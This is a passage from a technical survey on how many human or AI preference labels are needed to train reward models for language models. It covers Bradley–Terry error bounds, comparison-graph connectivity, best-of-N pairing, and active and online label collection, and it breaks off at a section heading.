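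Their bound isn't a good basis for a budget, though. With N items, it requires about d · N/ε² comparisons for an error of ε, ignoring logarithms, and N itself must be at least about d/ε². Together these imply d²/ε⁴ comparisons, against d/ε² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The first bound is higher because it is derived by treating the choice of pairs as random, which makes two comparisons involving the same item correlated. Shah and Zhu and their colleagues take the pairs as given, so the labels are independent even if items recur.

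### Neural-network rewards

Developers usually train the whole network, not just its last layer. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to such nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, so developers can't use it to calculate how many labels they need for a small target error.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound that does shrink. They assume that the reward is a smooth function of d inputs, where the smoothness β is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it and still get bounded values. For a network of suitable width and depth, the squared error in reward is then about

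n^(−β/(d + 2β))

leaving out constants and logarithms. The constants grow as the range of rewards widens and as the connectivity of the compared pairs weakens.

With ten inputs and a smoothness of 5, halving the squared error takes 16 times as many comparisons. With 100 inputs, it takes about 4 million times as many. An infinitely smooth reward would still need four times as many, while a linear reward needs only twice as many. Some of this slowness comes from the method of proof, but the dependence on the number of inputs, d, reflects a real difficulty, because a function that can vary freely in many directions takes a huge number of examples to learn.

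Luo and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest instead of the best one. Here they can assume that annotators have clear preferences. Under their margin condition, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with a probability below 1/2 + t is at most a constant times

t^(α/(1 − α))

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, halving t halves the limit on the share of close calls. If α is 0.75, halving t divides it by eight. Regret is then at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). With ten inputs and a smoothness of 5, halving this bound on regret takes 4,096 times as many comparisons without the margin condition, 256 times as many if α is 0.5, and close to 16 times as many as α approaches 1.

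This is compatible with the finding that near-ties carry the most information per label. The margin condition concerns choosing the best response, which depends on the order of the scores. A wide gap between the best response and its rivals makes their exact scores harder to learn, but the choice can still be right when the scores are somewhat wrong.

In simulations with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that regret fell and then rose as networks grew, with a broad range of sizes close to the minimum. Regret also rose when they replaced between 10% and 80% of the comparisons with ones whose win probabilities lay between 40% and 60%. These new probabilities had no connection to the true reward, so the experiment tests the effect of misleading labels as much as that of genuine near-ties, although Luo and colleagues present it as evidence for the value of clear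 preferences.

Taken literally, the theorem doesn't help to budget labels for a language model. It assumes a fixed list of possible responses, and the bound grows with the length of that list. In addition, d is the number of raw inputs. If a prompt and response together contain 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the network represents each token by 4,096 numbers, d is about 4 million.

### What dimension means for a pretrained model

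A pretrained language model already turns text into useful features. If the developer trains only a linear reward head, which is a set of weights on those features, d is at most the width of the model's final layer. That width is 4,096 in many models with about 8 billion parameters.

The relevant number can be much smaller, because the responses in a dataset may differ mainly along a few combinations of features. Let s_j be the average squared difference between the two responses in a pair along the j-th independent combination. The effective dimension is

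s_1/(s_1 + λ) + s_2/(s_2 + λ) + … + s_d/(s_d + λ)

A combination counts as nearly 1 if it varies a lot and nearly 0 if it hardly varies. If 300 of 4,096 combinations have an s_j of 100λ and the rest have an s_j of 0.01λ, the effective dimension is about 335. Zhu and colleagues use this sum in their proof but replace it with its upper limit, d. A positive λ reduces the effective dimension but adds the term λB² to the error.

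The formula uses only the features of the responses, so a planner can generate a sample of pairs, run them through the model and calculate the effective dimension before buying any labels.

Training the whole network also changes the features, and none of these theorems gives a usable d for that case. Using the number of parameters as d clearly overestimates how many labels are needed. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite an experiment in which comparisons among 80 images, which form at most 3,160 pairs, were enough to train a network with 5.9 million parameters. The network scored 0.92 on a test of how well it separated two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

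### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants to train a linear reward head with an effective dimension of 1,000. The target for the typical (root-mean-square) error in reward gaps is 0.2, which means a squared error of 0.04. True gaps are spread evenly between −4 and 4. If the size of the gap is largely unrelated to the other differences between responses, the large-sample formula becomes

n ≈ (effective dimension) / (average information per label × squared error)

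The average of p(1 − p) over these gaps is 0.12, so the developer needs about 207,000 comparisons. At Lambert's prices, human labels would cost between $207,000 and $2.1 million, and AI labels about $2,000 or less. Doubling the effective dimension doubles the budget, and halving the typical error quadruples it.

The table shows how the number of labels needed changes with the largest gap. The last column uses C = 1, λ = 0 and 95% confidence.

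| Largest gap | Gaps spread evenly | Every pair at the largest gap | Bound of Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 131,000 | 238,000 | 2.3 million |
| 4 | 207,000 | 1.4 million | 80 million |
| 8 | 400,000 | 75 million | 223 billion |

When reward gaps are spread evenly, doubling their range at most roughly doubles the number of labels needed, because a fair share of pairs still have small gaps. The number grows exponentially only when every pair has a large gap, and the theorem then squares the exponential factor. A planner should therefore find out how often annotators disagree before worrying about the largest possible gap.

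Ordering pairs correctly takes far fewer comparisons. If gaps are spread evenly up to 4, a reward model with a typical error of 0.2 would misorder about 2% of pairs. If the developer can accept 5%, the typical error can rise to 0.5, and about 33,000 comparisons are enough.

These percentages refer to the order of the true scores, which a developer can't observe. Even a perfect reward model would agree with only 83% of new labels from the same annotators, because they often choose the worse response. A test accuracy in the low eighties could therefore mean that the model has almost nothing left to learn about the order.

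### Published dataset sizes

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released just over 40,000 human-annotated comparisons from NVIDIA, covering general questions, science, coding and several languages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. These pairs include the HelpSteer3 data, 10,000 older human-annotated pairs, and pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad response and a weaker model wrote the good one. The developers reversed the usual roles because the pairs would otherwise have been too easy for the reward model.

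Larger collections rely on cheaper sources of labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses RLHFlow, a mixture of 796,391 pairs from eight open datasets. GPT-4 labelled the largest dataset, which has 340,025 pairs, and another 93,301 pairs come from the behaviour of Reddit users.

At the other extreme, MultiPref has only 10,461 pairs but four annotations for each. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the annotations were ties once pairs with very long texts were removed. Excluding those pairs and the ties leaves about 29,000 usable labels.

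From the number of labels in each dataset, we can use the worked budget to calculate the effective dimension the dataset could support if its labels followed the Bradley–Terry model and its gaps were spread evenly up to 4.

| Dataset | Labels | Effective dimension for a typical gap error of 0.2 | Effective dimension for 95% correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 29,000 | 140 | 880 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,000 | 190 | 1,200 |
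| Nemotron-Cascade | 82,000 | 400 | 2,500 |
| RLHFlow mixture | 796,391 | 3,800 | 24,000 |

The human-annotated datasets are therefore about the right size for learning the order with an effective dimension of around 1,000, but too small for learning gaps accurately at that dimension. They also fall far short of the worst-case bound, which for a largest gap of 4 requires about 100 times as many labels as the whole RLHFlow mixture contains. Yet Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on their 40,000 comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier results. Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the better of two responses, so these results are evidence that a model can learn a useful order from a modest dataset. They don't show whether the models learned the sizes of the gaps correctly.

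The published dataset sizes also don't show how many labels a developer should buy. They depend on what the developers could afford, and the leading laboratories don't publish theirs. The RLHFlow labels come from paid annotators, Reddit users and GPT-4, so they are unlikely to reflect a single set of true scores. The number of pairs can also overstate the number of independent judgements. If an annotator ranks four responses and the developer splits the ranking into six pairs, the ranking counts as only one observation in the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for this procedure.

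## Choosing which responses to compare

The σ²d/n rate applies only to the pairs that annotators compared. The error on all other pairs depends on which comparisons the developer chose. The developer can choose them before any labels arrive, using only the responses.

### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that annotators compare. Each line's weight is that pair's share of all comparisons. Shah and colleagues describe the graph with a d-by-d matrix called the Laplacian, L. Its entry for two different items is minus the share of comparisons between them, and its diagonal entry for an item is the share of comparisons that involve that item.

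Suppose the estimated scores are wrong by amounts v₁ to v_d. Then vᵀLv is the average of (v_j − v_k)² over all comparisons, or the mean squared error in the compared reward gaps. An error that is equal for every item changes no gap, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, corresponds to the error that is hardest to detect, the one that changes the compared gaps least among all errors that sum to zero and have squares summing to 1.

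We know that vᵀLv is at most about σ²d/n, and it is also at least λ₂ times the sum of the squared errors. Combining the two gives the bound of Shah and colleagues:

squared error summed over items ≤ C · σ²d / (λ₂n)

If the graph is in two unconnected pieces, λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite.

### Twenty items on the same budget

A developer with 20 items and 1,900 comparisons could compare all 190 pairs 10 times each, or line the items up in a chain and compare each of the 19 neighbouring pairs 100 times. With all pairs, λ₂ is 2/19, or about 0.105. With the chain, it is (2/19) · (1 − cos(π/20)), or about 0.0013, so the guarantee is about 81 times worse.

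To see how much worse the chain really is, consider a simpler linear model in which annotators report the gap itself, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The squared error summed over items is then exactly

σ² · tr(L†) / n

where tr(L†), the trace of the Laplacian's pseudo-inverse, is the sum of 1/λ over all the non-zero eigenvalues. It is 180.5 for all pairs and 1,263.5 for the chain, which is 7 times worse.

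The 7 is the average number of steps between two items in a chain of 20. The estimated gap between neighbours in the chain has a variance of σ²/100. The gap between items k steps apart is a sum of k such estimates, so its variance is k times as large. When annotators compare all pairs, the 10 direct comparisons of two items would alone give a variance of σ²/10, but the 18 indirect routes through a third item bring it down to σ²/100 for every pair.

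The eigenvalue bound gives 81 because it treats every error as equally hard to detect as the worst one. In the chain, the worst error is a gradual tilt, with each item scored slightly too high relative to the one before. This tilt accounts for 61% of the total variance, and the other 18 independent errors share the rest. The bound overstates the chain's error by a factor of about 12 but hardly overstates the error for all pairs, so it exaggerates the chain's disadvantage. The exaggeration grows with the number of items. With 1,000 items, the bound makes the chain look about 200,000 times worse than comparing all pairs, while the true figure in the linear model is 334.

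| Pairs compared | Distinct pairs | Eigenvalue bound, relative to all pairs | Linear-model error, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 190 | 1 | 1 |
| Every item against one fixed item | 19 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Two groups of 10, joined by one pair | 91 | 57 | 3.9 |
| Chain of neighbours | 19 | 81 | 7 |

Comparing every item with one fixed item uses as few distinct pairs as the chain but does far better, because no two items are more than two steps apart. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph with few lines per item but no bottlenecks. Pairing items at random a few times usually produces one.

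Shah and colleagues conjectured that the trace also determines the error for two-way choices. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves something close to this for Bradley–Terry annotators. Once each pair has many comparisons, the error depends on the graph's resistance when it is treated as an electrical network, and the average resistance between items is proportional to the trace. The paper's upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) bounds the largest error on any item, which matters to a developer who worries about a single badly scored item. Its upper and lower bounds also nearly match for well-connected graphs, apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the range of scores.

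The factor of 7 holds for Bradley–Terry annotators only if the items are close in quality. If the chain follows the order of quality and neighbours are 2 apart in true score, the chain is about five times *better* than comparing all pairs, because most of the 190 pairs then have near-certain answers, which give little information about the size of the gap. But a developer would need to know the order already to build that chain.

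### Every prompt has its own graph

A chatbot arena, where users vote on the answers of competing language models, fits this theory well. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in more than 26,000. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Ten thousand prompts with two responses each form a graph of 10,000 disconnected pairs, so λ₂ is zero and stays zero however many prompts are added.

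Only shared features can connect these graphs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparing a long poem with a short one gives evidence about the weight on length, and that weight applies to every other prompt. Zhu and colleagues replace the Laplacian with a matrix Σ, the average over comparisons of the products of feature differences, and note that Σ becomes the Laplacian when every item has its own feature. A feature's weight can be estimated only if the feature varies *within* pairs. If both poems in every pair have the same length, the dataset contains no evidence about the weight on length, however much length varies between prompts. If the longer poem always has proportionally more rhymes, the comparisons can't separate the effect of length from that of rhyme.

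Sun and colleagues argue that developers should also compare responses to different prompts, since the theory doesn't require the prompts to match. Such pairs usually differ in more ways, so they test more features, and they would help determine the constants that a threshold across prompts depends on. But it isn't clear what an annotator is judging when asked whether a sonnet is better than a tax calculation, and two annotators may interpret the question differently.

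### Connectivity for any reward model

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea to any class of reward functions. Take two functions f and g from the class, and measure how much they disagree about reward gaps on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest possible ratio:

λ = minimum over f and g of (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (mean squared disagreement on test pairs)

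If the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, λ is 1. If λ is close to zero, there are two reward functions that are almost identical on the training data but very different on the test data, and the training data can't show which is right. For separate items, λ is proportional to λ₂. For a linear reward head, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how much features vary between training pairs with how much they vary between test pairs. λ can be calculated without any labels.

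A richer class contains more candidates for f and g, so its connectivity cannot be higher. A poor λ for a linear head therefore rules out a good one for the whole network, so Pukdee and colleagues suggest calculating λ for the linear head even when the developer plans to train the whole network.

Like λ₂, this is a worst-case measure. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, and 999 of them vary as much in training pairs as in test pairs, but formality varies only a hundredth as much. Then λ is 0.01, and the error bound is 100 times larger than for matched data. In the linear model, the average error on test pairs is proportional to the sum, over features, of test variation divided by training variation. That sum rises from 1,000 to 1,099, or about 10%. A planner should look at both the worst-case and average figures, which can be calculated from the same features.

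### Trading gap size against connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues combine connectivity with the size of the true gaps to get a lower limit on accuracy. Pick any threshold k. The reward model orders a pair correctly if the true gap is at least k and the error in the gap is below k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k². So, with high probability,

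accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · (complexity) / (k²λ)

where the complexity term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and D is an unspecified constant. The bound holds for every k, so one can choose the k that gives the best result. Wider gaps raise this limit, and so does higher connectivity.

The bound is very cautious. For the target in the worked budget, a mean squared error of 0.04 with gaps spread evenly up to 4, the best k is about 0.68 and the bound guarantees an accuracy of 74%. If the errors are normally distributed, the real accuracy is about 98%. Halving the connectivity could double the squared error, which would lower the guarantee to 68% but the real accuracy only to about 97%.

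### A test on four public datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and trained a linear reward head for each dataset on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The researchers tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model.

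| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but performs better than both safety datasets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. They attribute UltraFeedback performing best overall, despite lower connectivity than SHP, to its larger gaps.

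Four datasets are enough to show that gap size alone doesn't determine accuracy, but too few to show that connectivity explains the rest. A linear regression with two explanatory variables has three parameters, including the intercept, so it would fit four points closely even if the variables were irrelevant. The datasets also differ in annotators and prompt topics, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because the test prompts are similar to its own.

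Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10 means that 99.995% of annotators agree, which is implausible for any of these datasets. The gaps come from the trained models, which may exaggerate them because a linear head with 4,096 weights can fit 10,000 pairs very closely. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set should be near 1, but the measured value is below 0.001. Either the training and test pairs differ more than their common origin suggests, or 10,000 pairs are too few to find the worst of 4,096 directions reliably. A better test would draw many training sets from a single dataset, with the same labels but different connectivity.

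### Coverage and pessimism

One under-tested feature in a thousand isn't safe to ignore, even if it raises the average error by only 10%. Zhu and colleagues show why with an example in which four responses to a prompt have two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
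| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Annotators compare B with C once and A with B in the other n − 1 comparisons. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the estimate of its weight becomes very precise as n grows. The first feature's weight is estimated from a single label. B is worse than C by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator still prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum-likelihood fitting gives the first feature a positive weight, A gets the highest score, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response loses 1.0 in true reward compared with D. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is, and for large n it is about 0.27.

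Their remedy, pessimism, is to find every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and give each policy the lowest reward that any of them implies, instead of using only the best-fitting set. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B, the second weight has a standard error of about 0.02, so D's score is at least about 0.06. The first weight could be almost anything, so A and B get very low pessimistic scores even if B won its one comparison. The policy therefore picks D, even though no annotator saw it.

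The general guarantee multiplies the estimation error by a coverage term, which depends on how well the compared pairs test the features of the best policy's responses. In the example, the term is about 1 for D and would be about √n for A. Leaving bad responses almost untested therefore doesn't harm a pessimistic policy, as long as the data cover the good ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

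Large datasets can have the same problem as a dataset with a single comparison on a crucial feature. They contain many rare features, and the reward model will get the sign of some of them wrong by chance. Training a policy amounts to a search for responses with high scores, so it can lead to responses whose scores are far too high even when the average error on test pairs is small. The worst-case error is therefore more useful here than the average error.

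Pessimism is hard to implement for a neural network because there is no simple way to list all the weights consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect. This holds only if the compared responses came from that model or a similar one, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on which responses annotators have compared. The developer can also change which responses are compared. Moving 100 of the 10,000 comparisons to B and C would cut the chance of a majority for B to less than one in 100,000, while barely reducing precision elsewhere.

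### Easy and hard pairs

A pair is easy to judge when one response is clearly better, and hard when the two are similar in quality. A dataset of only hard pairs resembles the chain, because it links each response to others of about the same quality, and errors accumulate between responses that are further apart. If all the pairs are easy, good responses are compared with bad ones, and the features that distinguish a good response from an excellent one may never differ between the two responses in a pair.

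Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items and a small neural network. They varied the rejected responses from mostly low-scoring (easy) to mostly high-scoring (hard), and adjusted the chosen responses so that the true reward stayed the same. Connectivity, measured on a slightly different scale from the one above, was 3.3 when they drew rejected responses uniformly. It peaked at about 4.0 when they slightly favoured easy ones, and fell to 0.03 at the easy extreme and 0.006 at the hard extreme. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

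In another simulation, they chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the reward gaps were wide, but not when they were so narrow that the labels were mostly noise. A developer whose annotators split almost evenly on most pairs should therefore look for pairs with wider gaps before trying to improve connectivity.

### Best-of-N pairs

A common way to get wider gaps is to generate N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either a random other response (best-versus-random) or the worst one (best-versus-worst). With N = 2, both methods are ordinary comparisons.

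*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* derives what a reward model learns from such pairs. The analysis assumes a judge who never errs, and is simplest when the rejected response comes from a separate draw. Let F be the share of generated responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are many possible responses, the learned gap between two of them is close to

(N − 1) · log(F / F′) for best-versus-random
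(N − 1) · [log(F / F′) + log((1 − F′) / (1 − F))] for best-versus-worst

The order is correct, but the size of the gap depends only on N and on how the two responses rank among those the model generates, not on their true scores.

| Responses compared | Best-versus-random, N = 4 | Best-versus-random, N = 16 | Best-versus-worst, N = 4 | Best-versus-worst, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 50th percentile | 1.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 33 |
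| 99th and 90th percentile | 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 36 |

Best-versus-random pairs thus barely separate excellent responses from very good ones, although a well-trained policy has to choose between such responses. Because the reward gaps grow with N, a developer who changes N should also retune β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In practice the rejected response comes from the same N candidates, so the better response always wins and the labels don't limit the size of the gaps. The paper proves that if the scores have a fixed limit, the learned reward still approaches the formulas above as N grows.

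A larger N also reduces connectivity, in the worst case exponentially. As N grows, best-versus-random approaches a graph in which every line leads to the best response, and best-versus-worst approaches a single line between the best response and the worst. The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In simulation, N = 2 became as accurate as larger values at about 8,000 comparisons, and at 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, a larger N helped with few pairs and made little difference with many, but N = 2 never did better than larger values. Best-versus-worst beat best-versus-random only with few pairs.

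In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. That is a quarter as many labels, but each best-of-16 label takes much more work. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The paper's figure of about log₂N, which would be four for N = 16, is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as with N = 2, and 14 of every 15 results would go unused. Even an annotator who could pick the best of 16 in a single reading would have to read twice as much text in total. A large N saves human effort mainly when people can judge at a glance, as with the paper's example of images.

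The formulas suggest that developers can also widen the gaps that matter by changing what the model generates. The learned gap between two responses widens when more of the generated responses fall between them in quality. To train a reward model that separates harmful from acceptable answers, a developer would therefore want many mediocre ones. The researchers tested this with N = 4 by making responses in a chosen quality range more or less common. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing middling responses helped, although the researchers advise generating many nearly correct solutions for reasoning tasks. They explain that the model's typical answers already scored as high as the correct answers in the test, so its middling responses were not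 like the near-misses in the test. A developer should therefore first check where the generated responses fall in quality relative to the pairs the reward model will score.

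## Choosing comparisons as the labels come in

A developer can calculate connectivity before buying any labels. Once some labels have arrived, active collection uses them to choose which pairs are worth labeling next.

### Why earlier answers save labels

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and annotators always pick the better response. Let ε be the angle, in radians, between the estimated weights and the true ones. If the features vary equally in all directions, the two sets of weights order a random pair differently with probability ε/π. At ε = 0.1, that is about 3% of pairs. The estimated weights already order the other 97% correctly, so labeling those pairs does nothing to correct the estimate. Random pairs therefore become less useful as the estimate improves, and reducing the error to ε takes on the order of d/ε random comparisons.

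The developer can, however, easily find the useful pairs by looking for small estimated reward gaps. The estimated weights can misorder a pair only if their error is larger than its estimated gap, so nearly all the mistakes are among these pairs. If the developer asks only about them, a steady share of the answers will be informative. Halving the error then takes on the order of d comparisons, no matter how small the error already is, so the total is on the order of d · log(1/ε). With 1,000 features and a target error of 0.001, the two formulas give a million random comparisons and about 7,000 chosen ones, ignoring constants.

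### The localisation method

Comparison Linear Regression, which combines comparisons with a few scores, achieves the faster rate through a procedure called localisation. Xu and colleagues take it from earlier work on classification by Awasthi, Balcan and Long. It works as follows:

1. Collect labels for a batch of random pairs and fit a direction for the weights.
2. Generate new pairs and keep only those whose estimated reward gap is below a limit b.
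3. Ask annotators about the pairs that remain.
4. Refit the direction to the new answers, considering only directions within a distance r of the current one.
5. Reduce b and r, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The restriction in step 4 is essential because the pairs in step 3 barely differ along the current direction, so their answers give almost no information about it. Without the restriction, a fit could reverse that direction and still agree with nearly all the new answers, while misordering the wide-gap pairs that the developer has stopped asking about.

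Localisation needs fewer labels but many more unlabelled pairs. If the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the estimated weights have length 1, only about one random pair in 180 has an estimated gap below 0.01. The extra pairs add little cost because generating responses with a language model costs far less than having people judge them.

The proof is too loose to use for budgeting. Its error term is exp(−Cn / (d · log³(md))), where m is the number of direct scores and C is an unspecified constant. With d = 1,000 features and m = 100 scores, the cubed logarithm is about 1,500, so unless C is large, the guarantee requires more comparisons than random collection at any ordinary target. Agnostic noise also adds a floor of about ν² to the squared error.

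### When close calls are coin flips

Localisation relies on comparisons between responses with similar rewards, which annotators find hardest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the reward gap g is small, an annotator picks the better response with probability about 1/2 + g/4. A majority vote needs about 270 labels to order a pair correctly 95% of the time if the gap is 0.2, and about 1,100 if it is 0.1.

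If each round of localisation halves the typical gap, each round needs four times as many labels as the one before. The last round then takes about three-quarters of the total, and the total grows as d/ε². Random pairs have the same rate under Bradley–Terry, so active choice can reduce only the constant factor.

That reduction may still be worthwhile. In the worked budget of 207,000 comparisons, the average information per label was 0.12, and a near-tie provides 0.25. Asking annotators mostly about near-ties would cut the budget to about 100,000, provided the features of those pairs varied as much as those of other pairs.

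The developer can gain more by also looking for pairs whose features differ widely. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs that explore the feature space and have moderate reward differences. Moderate gaps can be better than near-ties because stretching all the feature differences in a pair by the same factor widens the reward gap in proportion, and the label gives the most information about the weights when that gap is about 2.4. At that gap, about 92% of annotators would agree.

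Active choice saves many more comparisons when some pairs are far easier than others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) aims to order every pair in a fixed set correctly. Its greedy algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each reward gap and asks about the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. The algorithm skips a pair with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 because its order is already settled, even though the interval is wide. An interval from −0.4 to 0.8 is narrower but includes zero, so that pair needs more comparisons.

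In their example, d pairs each depend on a separate feature. All have a gap of 1 except the last, whose gap is ε. A method that always picks the pair with the widest interval needs about d/ε² labels, because it spreads them over all the pairs until the last one is settled. The greedy algorithm needs about d + 1/ε². With 1,000 pairs and a last gap of 0.1, the first method needs 100,000 labels and the greedy algorithm needs 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every gap were 0.1, both would need about 100,000.

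The example also shows a drawback of trying to order every pair. If the last gap were 0.01, about 10,000 of the greedy algorithm's 11,000 labels would go to a single pair, and getting that pair wrong would lower the true reward by only 0.01. A developer who cares about the final policy should stop collecting labels for a pair once its gap is clearly small.

The d · log(1/ε) rate can still hold when answers are noisy if annotators remain reliable on close calls. Xu and colleagues note that it holds in theory when the chance of a wrong answer is at most η on every pair, for some η below one half, but the algorithm that achieves it is too slow to run. The best fast algorithm they knew of needed d raised to a power proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)⁴, which is already 16 when η is 0.25.

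### Exploration with a changing policy

The methods above choose from a fixed pool of pairs, but a developer training a language model can also change the pool. In online RLHF, the current policy generates responses, annotators compare them, and the developer updates the policy before it generates the next batch. Later batches therefore include responses that the starting model would rarely have produced.

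The simplest version relies on the policy's randomness to produce varied responses. More elaborate algorithms add an exploration bonus, which favours responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high. Pessimism about uncertain rewards suits a fixed dataset, where an overestimate does lasting harm because no new labels will correct it. In online training, the policy produces the overestimated response, annotators reject it, and the estimate falls.

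Chen and colleagues introduced an online algorithm in 2025, called SE-POPO, whose label requirement doesn't grow exponentially with the range of rewards. SE-POPO avoids the lopsided comparisons behind the exponential growth by gradually improving the opponent:

1. Use the starting model as the opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. After each round, choose a new policy that fits the labels so far, with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent.
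3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and return to step 2. Do this about R times, where R is the range of rewards.

If the opponent is far worse than the best response, the best response beats it almost every time, so a policy with nearly the same win rate must also be clearly better than the opponent. The labels can't yet show how far that policy is from the best, but it has gained at least a fixed amount of reward. After about R such gains, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than that of the opponent's response, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. The bonus is based on the win rate for the same reason, whereas earlier algorithms based it on the reward itself.

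Limiting the loss in true reward to ε then takes on the order of d · R⁷/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the win probability is a weighted sum of d features. This assumption doesn't fit naturally with the nonlinear Bradley–Terry formula, but Chen and colleagues also give a more general version.

Removing an exponential doesn't necessarily make the bound smaller at realistic ranges. For R = 8, R⁷ is about 2.1 million, less than the factor of 8.9 million in Zhu and colleagues' bound but far more than exp(8), about 3,000. R⁷ doesn't fall below exp(R) until the range exceeds about 21, when fewer than one annotator in a billion would choose the worst response over the best.

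SE-POPO had a small advantage in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the annotator. After three rounds, the model trained with SE-POPO beat the starting model on 73.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for online training without a bonus. A separate test supports the argument about opponents. The win rate after three rounds was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the starting model.

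### A later bound, and a case for plain sampling

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how a bonus for uncertainty can lead an algorithm to collect the wrong comparisons. In its example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. An earlier algorithm gives B and C a bonus because their rewards relative to A are uncertain. It then draws both responses in each comparison from the resulting policy, so it mostly compares B with C, which gives no information about A. With at least 16% probability, the policy remains poor for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If r/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

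Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret, which is the total shortfall over T rounds, grows as

T^((β + 1)/(β + 2))

and depends only polynomially on the number of responses and the range of rewards. To halve the average shortfall per round, the developer needs about four times as many rounds if β is close to zero and eight times as many if β is 1.

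The bound requires the reference model's probabilities to roughly match people's preferences. Whenever people strongly prefer one response to another, the model must be at most κ times as likely to produce the worse response as the better one, and the regret grows with κ^β. This requirement is plausible after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, but it could fail for a skill that the demonstrations didn't cover. The theorem also applies only to a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

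An exploration bonus may not be necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that regret grows only as log T if the developer trains on the best current estimate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy's probability for every response within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's, so ordinary sampling will eventually produce every response that matters. But the same factor multiplies the regret bound. It is 2.7 when β is 1, the value in their simulations, and about 5 × 10²¹ when β is 0.02, so the bound is useful only when the penalty is strong.

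### Google DeepMind's experiment

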